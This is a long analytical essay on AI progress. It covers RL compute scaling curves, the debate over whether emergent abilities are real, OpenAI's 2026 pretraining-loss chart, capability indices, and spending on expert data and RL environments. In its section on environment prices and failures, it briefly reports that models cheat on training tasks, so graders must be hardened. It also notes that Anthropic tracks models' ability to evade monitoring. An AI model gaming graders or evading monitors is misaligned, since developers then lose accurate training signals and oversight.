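Charts from finished products can't separate the effect of compute from everything else a lab changed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran controlled experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Most used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, of which the researchers kept 1,000 for testing. They described the share of test problems solved, R, with an S-shaped curve:

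R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- C is the RL compute used so far.
- R₀ is the starting score.
- A is the ceiling, the score that training would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

ScaleRL had a B of about 2 in the comparison runs. At that value, a model has made 20% of its possible gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. Going from 20% to 80% takes only four times the compute, and there is little left to gain after that. B would have to be about 0.3 for the same improvement to take 10,000 times the compute. The comparison with Ord's figure is loose, because this one measures progress towards a ceiling and Ord's measures accuracy on AIME. But the slope depends on the recipe and on which part of the curve someone measures.

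Khatri and colleagues found that some choices raise the ceiling, while others mainly determine how fast a model approaches it.

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Longer attempts, up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More problems per training step | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Better loss function | Higher ceiling |
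| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Generating new attempts while training continues | Faster progress |
| Different ways of scaling rewards or averaging losses | Mostly small changes in speed |

A method that looks best in a short run can therefore do worse than others in a long one. The effects of the design choices also overlap. When the researchers undid one choice at a time in the complete ScaleRL recipe, the ceiling hardly moved and the main difference was in speed.

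Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half, and the second half followed the prediction closely. This is good evidence that labs can plan RL runs, at least over a doubling of compute. It is much weaker evidence about runs with tens or thousands of times more compute, as in the forecasts. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

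The ceiling is specific to the model, set of problems and training recipe. Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. At some point, a lab gains more by starting again from a better base model than by continuing to train the old one.

### Straight lines and S-curves

The middle of an S-curve looks almost straight, so Ord's lines and the curve above can describe the same training run. To compare them, Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model, and both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling. A run on mathematics and code levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions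 were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

A lab that has seen only steady gains can't yet know whether a ceiling is near. This applies to Meta, whose *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) has the best recent chart from a large developer. Meta reports that the model's success rate on training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. The share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts and the accuracy on tasks the model hadn't seen also rose. Muse Spark therefore showed no sign of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found, although they saw it most clearly with hundreds of attempts.

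RL seems to widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve depending on its starting ability. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics helped a base model with one kind of puzzle it had rarely solved, raising the share it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On competition mathematics, that share fell more often than it rose.

### The share of training that goes to RL

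Few developers say how much of their compute goes to RL. According to Khatri and colleagues, RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. In mid-2025, SemiAnalysis still described labs' spending on RL as generally small. A month later, xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the model's RL used as much compute as its pretraining.

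*Introducing Composer 1.5* gives the clearest later figure. Cursor trained the model with 20 times as much RL as its predecessor, starting from the same pretrained model, and used more compute for post-training than had gone into pretraining. Cursor reports that results on its internal programming benchmark kept improving, with the largest gains on hard tasks. So RL can still improve a model after it has used more compute than pretraining. But Cursor was specialising the model for programming, which has many checkable tasks, and a general assistant might benefit less from the same split of compute.

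In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, put the training compute of most Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has since clarified that this figure includes RL. The largest models may have used more. But 10²⁶ FLOP is only about ten times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro, so the models below that limit can't owe their abilities to an enormous increase in raw RL compute.

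Ord expected compute to contribute less to progress from late 2025, and the Anthropic figure fits that. That doesn't mean progress slowed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to RL. The timing doesn't match exactly, because OpenAI didn't release o1 until that September. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are hard to check, and most benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check.

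The best split of compute between pretraining and RL is still unsettled. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) calculates that, in a simplified mathematical model, pretraining gets the largest share, and RL's share first rises and then falls as the budget grows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied chess models trained first on human games and then with RL. Longer pretraining kept increasing the share of problems that the models could solve when given many attempts. Rush reports a similar result for a Cursor product in *A technical report on Composer 2*, writing that reducing the pretraining loss led to better results after RL.

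### How far logarithmic returns can go

Once RL takes up much of the training budget, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the budget. If the budget grows four- to fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. If Ord's slopes hold, raising a benchmark score from 20% to 80% would take between five and six years. If better methods also tripled the productivity of each unit of RL compute every year, it would take a little over three years.

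A slow rise in a success rate can still make a large practical difference. A model that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. The gain of 0.9 percentage points per step lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same odds, although the next such gain may require another large increase in compute.

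Higher inference costs also matter less for some purposes than others. A company can't spend $1,000 on each question from a subscriber paying $20 a month, but it could spend far more on a proof or drug design that it needs to find only once. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. A lab can check the solutions found this way and train its next model on them.

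The price of a given ability also falls quickly, by very roughly five- to tenfold a year according to Epoch AI. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, an OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. By December, a newer one needed about 5 million and cost about a third as much. Some of the decline may be specific to benchmarks, since small models distilled from large ones often do better on tests than in other work.

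If RL has a ceiling for each model and set of tasks, going far beyond human data means repeatedly raising that ceiling. Cursor had to do this during a single run. Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and generated harder ones, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. For some of these tasks, a model removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. Nobody has to write these tasks, but they still depend on existing programs and tests. The other way to raise the ceiling is to train a better base model, which again requires more text, and text is in short supply.

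## Does scaling still bring new capabilities?

Newer models can still do things that older ones couldn't. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI improved its models mostly through post-training, and their pretraining loss changed little. The loss fell much faster in 2026, and that autumn one of OpenAI's models solved or made progress on hundreds of open mathematical problems. The leading labs haven't disclosed how much of their recent progress came from synthetic data.

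### Abilities that appear suddenly

The forecast requires only that each generation of models can do tasks the previous one couldn't. A stronger claim is that abilities appear suddenly, at a scale nobody predicted. If that is true, models may soon be able to do a task even if they have made no progress on it for years.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made the strong claim well known in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extending the trend in the smaller models' performance wouldn't have predicted it. They plotted published scores from several model families against training compute. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose well above chance.

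| Ability | Models | Training compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Answering MMLU exam questions better than chance | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

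The last row shows why it is risky to conclude much from a flat line. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on that test, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any major change to the architecture. Its 62-billion-parameter version was still near chance, but the 540-billion-parameter version, which used about ten times the compute, was well above it.

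Wei and colleagues warned that better data can lower the compute an ability requires. Meta's LLaMA-13B soon outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because of more training tokens and better filtering. The benefit of training models to follow instructions also looked emergent at first. In one set of experiments, this training helped only much larger models and worsened those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design.

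### How scoring can create a jump

The earlier example of a ten-step proof can also explain sudden jumps in test scores. If a model gets each of ten steps right independently with probability p, and any mistake makes the result wrong, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right (p) | Steps right, on average | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
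| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

An improvement from 50% to 80% per step barely changes the last column, but a further rise to 95%, half as large, lifts the success rate from 11% to 60%. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model had suddenly gained an ability, although it had been improving at the steps all along.

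Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes about six in a thousand ten-step tasks. On a test of 100 such tasks, it would more likely than not score zero.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring accounts for most claims of emergence. They tested four models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only a completely correct answer counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they instead counted the wrong digits in the same answers, the models improved smoothly with size. With a larger set of test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance under the all-or-nothing scoring.

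They then looked at BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, which gave credit only for choosing the correct option or for matching the expected answer exactly. When they rescored one model family with the Brier score, which gives credit for assigning more probability to the correct option, its jumps disappeared. They also created apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

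Wei's team had partly anticipated the argument. On six emergent tasks, they found that as small models grew, they assigned more probability to the correct answers even while their scores stayed flat. The team still considered scoring an incomplete explanation. It didn't account for why the individual steps became better than random, and many of the tasks involved choosing between a few options rather than getting a long chain of steps right.

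The dispute continues. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites evidence of jumps in performance even under continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that a sudden rise in a test score proves little, but reports that continuous measures of what happens inside small models also show discontinuous changes.

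For the forecast, Schaeffer and colleagues' argument counts more against the surprise of new abilities than against the abilities themselves. Much valuable work is all-or-nothing. A proof with one wrong step is invalid, and a program with one serious bug may be useless. So a model that improves steadily at the individual steps will go from useless to useful over a fairly narrow range of scale. Developers could predict this by measuring performance on each step, but for many tasks nobody knows what the steps are or how reliable each must be.

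### Thresholds in pretraining loss

If better data can lower the scale at which an ability appears, then model size and compute are poor predictors of whether a model will have it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI tested pretraining loss as a predictor instead. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They also saved copies of three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, during training to see how scores changed as the loss fell.

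Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, no model did better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to rise. Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

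Du and colleagues also found the threshold on the exam questions when they measured the probability of the correct option, which changes continuously. The Brier score showed it less clearly because it had begun to improve earlier. They discounted this because a model can improve its Brier score without getting better at the task. For example, on a question with four options, a model that doesn't know the answer scores 1.5 on average if it puts all its confidence in a random option, but 0.75 if it gives each option 25%, where lower is better.

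This result would make a shortage of text more serious, because under the scaling law a fixed stock of text sets a minimum loss. If an ability appears only below that minimum, pretraining a larger model on the same text won't produce it. But Du's team compared models trained on one fixed mixture of data, and the relationship between loss and ability can change with the mixture. In the rewriting experiments by Roberts and colleagues, synthetic text lowered the loss considerably but left accuracy on multiple-choice questions almost unchanged. The models in Du's experiments were also base models, so the results don't show what RL can add at a given loss.

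Predicting a particular ability is harder than predicting an average over many tests. On a multiple-choice question, whether a model picks the right option depends partly on how much probability it gives each wrong one, but pretraining loss measures only the probability it gives the token that actually comes next. Researchers have had some success using small models to predict the average error of larger ones, but a lab can't tell from that average which new tasks its next model will be able to do.

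### OpenAI's loss curve

Labs rarely publish the loss of their best models, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. The release, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), also proposed that developers use this measure to agree on limits to how fast they advance. Pachocki thinks most other AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data.

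Log-perplexity is the same quantity as pretraining loss. Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Reversing the logarithm gives a typical probability per token, which is easier to interpret. The table combines figures from Pachocki's post, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with two from *Anthropic の研究* (2026) on the Japanese news site oaoage.

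| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

These small differences multiply over a long text. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the probability of the correct token rises by a factor of 1.16 on average. Over 100 tokens, that makes the actual text more than three million times as probable.

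OpenAI measured all of this on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. Code is more predictable than most prose, so these numbers can't be compared with the 1.97 from the scaling law or Du's threshold of 2.2.

Pachocki's figure of 0.76 resembles one of Du's thresholds but is much weaker evidence. It describes one model, identified after it had succeeded, and that success may also have depended on the model's post-training. Nobody is known to have named the level in advance. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making roughly this objection, that no one had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is more useful because it is a prediction, though a vague one.

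### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). In this fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate but just under one year at the later rate. A further fall to 0.69 would take about five months at the later rate.

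The sevenfold figure depends on how the lines are fitted. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR got estimates from four to ten times with different fits. There are only 13 models, and the earlier ones don't really lie on a line. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for nearly three years. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and steady improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards.

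Part of the flat stretch may come from a change of tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. GPT-4o introduced one whose vocabulary is about twice the size of GPT-4's. Larger vocabularies usually need fewer tokens for the same text, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict. If the new tokeniser used 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would go from 0.91 to about 0.96. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart may hide real progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Ord, who had argued that RL scales badly, suspects that the curve's whole shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

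A change in training data could also exaggerate the recent fall, because the test text is code and a lab can lower its loss on code by training on more of it. In the experiments by Roberts and colleagues, adding rewrites lowered the loss on code far more than the average loss. Models can also generate and check code more easily than other text. If OpenAI added a great deal of synthetic code in 2026, the curve would drop steeply even if its models had improved only slightly at predicting other text. OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether this happened.

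A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. That date is close to the break in METR's chart. gw isn't certain of this explanation, but thinks a more dramatic one should be accepted only if it is more convincing.

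Anthropic's data gives some support to this account. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in response to Pachocki's post. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. OpenAI's earlier stagnation therefore probably explains part of the size of its break. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster.

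Whatever the cause, the fall in loss counts against the strongest version of the data wall claim, that a shortage of human text has already stopped pretraining from improving. Raschka takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining never stopped improving and just got less attention than RL. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published losses on new human prose as well as on code.

### Similar loss, different ability

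Kaplan's main argument against using loss to set limits is that it misses the effect of RL. This must be true, since log-perplexity is measured on the base model, before any RL. For the same reason, the figures are useful for comparing models whose pretraining was about equally good. oaoage lists several of Kaplan's examples with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's counterpart to Epoch AI's capability index.

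| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 shows the effect of better pretraining alone. It was larger than GPT-4o, had a distinctly lower loss, and scored 10 points higher. But it still scored 12 points below o3, whose loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's.

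OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 is the clearest public evidence that a lab can make large gains without better prediction of human text. Mowshowitz concludes that this progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of training. The reasoning models o1 and o3 also write far more tokens before they answer, so part of the 15.5 points comes from this extra computation, which GPT-4o wasn't trained to use. Training on tasks similar to the index's benchmarks will also raise a model's score. Pretraining was still necessary, since RL needs a base model that sometimes succeeds.

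According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan raises two other objections to basing limits on loss. A developer can shift the loss by changing the training mixture or the test format. A limit on loss would also push labs towards RL, which might be the more dangerous way to advance.

### What capability indices show

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. For a mathematics index built to be comparable with its main one, Epoch AI models the chance that a given model answers question j correctly as

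σ(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))

- θ is the model's ability.
- bⱼ is the difficulty of the question.
- aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.
- σ turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Epoch AI estimates all of these together and rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The units depend on the statistical model and the choice of benchmarks, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150. This affects any claim that progress has doubled in speed.

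As noted earlier, Epoch AI's main index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. In April 2026, the organisation tested whether other measures also showed acceleration. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to each of four measures and judged each curve by how well it predicted the following six months. There was strong evidence of acceleration in the main index, the mathematics index and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Across these three, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

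The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI says haven't been the focus of recent RL. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, too little to rule out a change in trend. Still, the pattern fits the idea that RL improves the skills labs train for more than other skills.

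The 2026 fall in loss is puzzling because neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's has risen faster since early 2026, although a sudden improvement in pretraining should presumably have shown up in both. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes, METR's Megan Kinniment and colleagues suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Better use of tokens could have raised the index while loss was flat, and falling loss could then have kept the index rising, but no faster than before. METR calls this a hypothesis, and the note had less review than its usual reports.

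Alternatively, the index may no longer measure the abilities that improved. In 2026 the best models began to solve open problems in mathematics, and an ordinary benchmark can't include questions whose answers nobody knows.

Results for Anthropic's models are somewhat different. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold acceleration on AECI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's overall estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI systems doing AI research, but EconoTimes notes that it cited no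 decisive evidence for this.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers a rival explanation that is more closely related to synthetic training. nostalgebraist points out that the acceleration that year was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's showed no such break until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If OpenAI's break came from large-scale RL on reasoning, nostalgebraist suggests, Anthropic's may have come from the same change made later. On that account, the gain comes from a one-time change of method, and a lab that has already made it shouldn't expect another doubling from the same source. METR had much more evidence than nostalgebraist did, but most of it is secret, so outsiders can't easily choose between the two explanations.

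### Proofs of open problems

The mathematics results of autumn 2026 are the best evidence for new capabilities in the weak sense, which is all the forecast needs. On 6 October, OpenAI published a large collection of results from an unreleased model. The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* put the total at 722 papers. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive service at the time. The company also released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, the language AlphaProof uses, so that a computer can check them.

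Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that the papers contained solutions to or progress on 372 previously unsolved math problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says the model had been given about 4,000 such problems, mostly with a single prompt, so its success rate was about 9%, counting partial progress.

A model can't copy a proof of an open problem from its training text, because the text doesn't contain one. The training text presumably did include most of the techniques the model used, and for one famous result, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a mathematician disputes how much of the method was OpenAI's own. But in mathematics, going "beyond human data" would have to mean combining known techniques into a proof that nobody had found. Earlier language models produced nothing comparable.

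The ten-step example suggests how this could happen without any sudden change inside the models. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the proof in fewer than 2% of attempts. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds in 37%. To someone who sees only the results, that looks like a jump from solving almost no open problems to solving a great many. A proof checker helps further because a model can try repeatedly and keep an attempt that works. At a success rate of just under 2%, 100 attempts give an 83% chance of at least one correct proof.

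These results may not extend to work that a program can't check, and they don't show which part of training produced them. Pachocki links them to a base model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that RL could have contributed at least as much. Many attempts and long reasoning on each problem may also have contributed. A lab could separate the effects of the base model and post-training by giving the same problems to the new base model with the old post-training and to an old base model with the new post-training, but OpenAI has published no such test.

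### What the labs haven't disclosed

Pachocki's chart plots loss against date but doesn't give the compute, number of tokens or share of synthetic text used to train each model. Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from OpenAI's use of larger training runs. If the loss fell at constant compute, the improvement must have come from better algorithms or better data. To tell which, outsiders would also need to know how the training mixture changed.

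Kaplan has disclosed a little more about Anthropic, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years and that most of its 2026 models used less compute than outsiders had assumed. But "algorithmic progress" in this sense usually covers anything that gets more from the same compute, including better optimisers and better data, such as useful synthetic text.

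METR saw internal evidence, so it might have been able to say more, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, even by those who saw it.

Epoch AI notes that labs began using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and longer written reasoning within the same few months. Nearly every model that had one of these had all of them, so we can't tell from the trend in benchmark scores how much each contributed to the acceleration in 2024.

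According to oaoage, Anthropic now plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers and to track several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would help show how fast models are improving, but not how much of the improvement came from synthetic data.

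## What human data do the largest labs still need?

The largest labs still need people to supply knowledge and skills that they can't get from the web or their own models, and they spend more on this each year. They buy tasks, worked solutions and marking criteria from experts, as well as software in which models can practise. How long the labs will need to do this depends partly on whether better learning methods arrive before the labs have documented most kinds of work.

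### How people build an RL environment

An RL environment determines what a model can do, such as run code or click buttons, and what happens when it does. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In an example from Barber and Denain, a model has to make a pivot table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and a program compares the result with a reference solution. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks. Programming tasks more often have their own environments, because another code repository costs little to set up.

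Software can produce programming tasks almost automatically. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, describes a public pipeline called SWE-rebench. It starts with 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to open-source projects, and selects those that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model works out how to install each project. The pipeline then keeps a task only if at least one test fails without the programmer's fix, and the fix makes every failing test pass without breaking any others. This leaves 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original number. Another method, SWE-smith, gets more tasks out of the same projects by having a model plant bugs in them.

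These tasks all depend on programs and tests that people wrote for other purposes, although nobody writes the tasks themselves by hand. Kourabi and Patel believe demand is high enough for buyers to acquire defunct start-ups just for their private code.

Most professions have no comparable public archive of finished, testable work. In medicine or finance, engineers build the software, and professionals design the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide how to mark them. Kourabi and Patel report that people still write most rubrics, although some companies are trying to have models write them. Expert time is expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October.

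More than 35 start-ups sell environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Larger data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to supply mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. Mercor bought the environment start-up Deeptune in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Labs also build their own environments, which saves them the vendors' margins and keeps their training priorities secret. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently brought substantially more of the work in-house.

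### Prices and failures

Barber and Denain collected these prices in early 2026, mostly from people who build or buy environments:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |
| Compute used to train on one task | about $2,400 |

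The last figure is an estimate from Mechanize, which sells environments and benefits if labs believe that cheap tasks waste compute. If the estimate is right, the task makes up 8% to 45% of the combined cost of task and compute, so a lab that trains on a faulty task wastes more money on compute than it spent on the task.

Models find ways to cheat on tasks, and one founder said it takes many rounds of testing to make a grader robust. A hastily made copy of a website may have so many bugs that a model learns nothing useful from it. If a model never solves a task, the task may be impossible, so a builder can have a second expert attempt it without seeing the solution.

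Contractors' work can also be hard to check. A researcher at a newer lab asked how a company can make sure that its contractors are "not just using LLMs". If they are, the lab is paying expert rates for synthetic data. One founder said that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard.

### Spending on human data

Labs don't publish what they spend on human data, and the available figures vary in quality. ForkLog's *Office AI* repeats figures for OpenAI that The Information reported in 2025, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* repeats a figure from Forbes. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* says there are no good statistics and gives a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders, some of whom profit if the market looks large. Will Depue's July 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data* gives no source for its estimate.

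| Date | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $1 billion that year, $8 billion by 2030 | OpenAI's planned spending on experts and RL environments | ForkLog |
| September 2025 | over $1 billion in the following year | RL environments, as discussed at Anthropic and reported by The Information | Barber and Denain |
| December 2025 | over $10 billion that year | All labs' spending on training data | *Feeding the machine* |
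| July 2026 | about $7 billion a year | All vendors, excluding labs' in-house work | Depue |
| November 2026 | about $500 million a year | Six Chinese labs' spending with US data-labelling firms | EconoTimes |

The two industry totals may be compatible, since Depue's excludes work that labs do themselves. Anthropic's figure is an amount the company discussed spending, and nobody outside it knows how much it then spent.

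The best evidence of growth comes from Mercor. Its financial documents, seen by The Information, show gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make large general-purpose AI models. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualised gross revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Some of this growth may be business that moved from Scale AI, a rival that several labs mostly stopped using after Meta absorbed much of it.

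However, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, OpenAI forecast that its annual spending on training data would fall from $500 million to $200 million. It isn't clear when OpenAI made the forecast or what it counted as training data. If it counted only licensed text and similar datasets, payments to experts could still be rising.

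Mercor's gross revenue includes what it pays its contractors, which is about two-thirds of the total according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's report. That comes to roughly $410 million for the half-year, enough for about 8 million hours of work at an average of $50 an hour. If the contractors had spent all that time typing new text at 40 words a minute, they would have produced about 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. This spending makes sense only if an hour of an expert's work is worth far more than the ordinary text a person could type in that hour.

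Labs still pay for existing text, but the known deals are smaller. Quartz (2026) reports that Reddit's data licensing contracts were worth $203 million over two to three years, a third of what Mercor took in over six months. Many deals are secret, but Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) examined 73 public ones in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. They found that data aggregators got most of the value, while documented royalties for the people who created the data rounded to zero.

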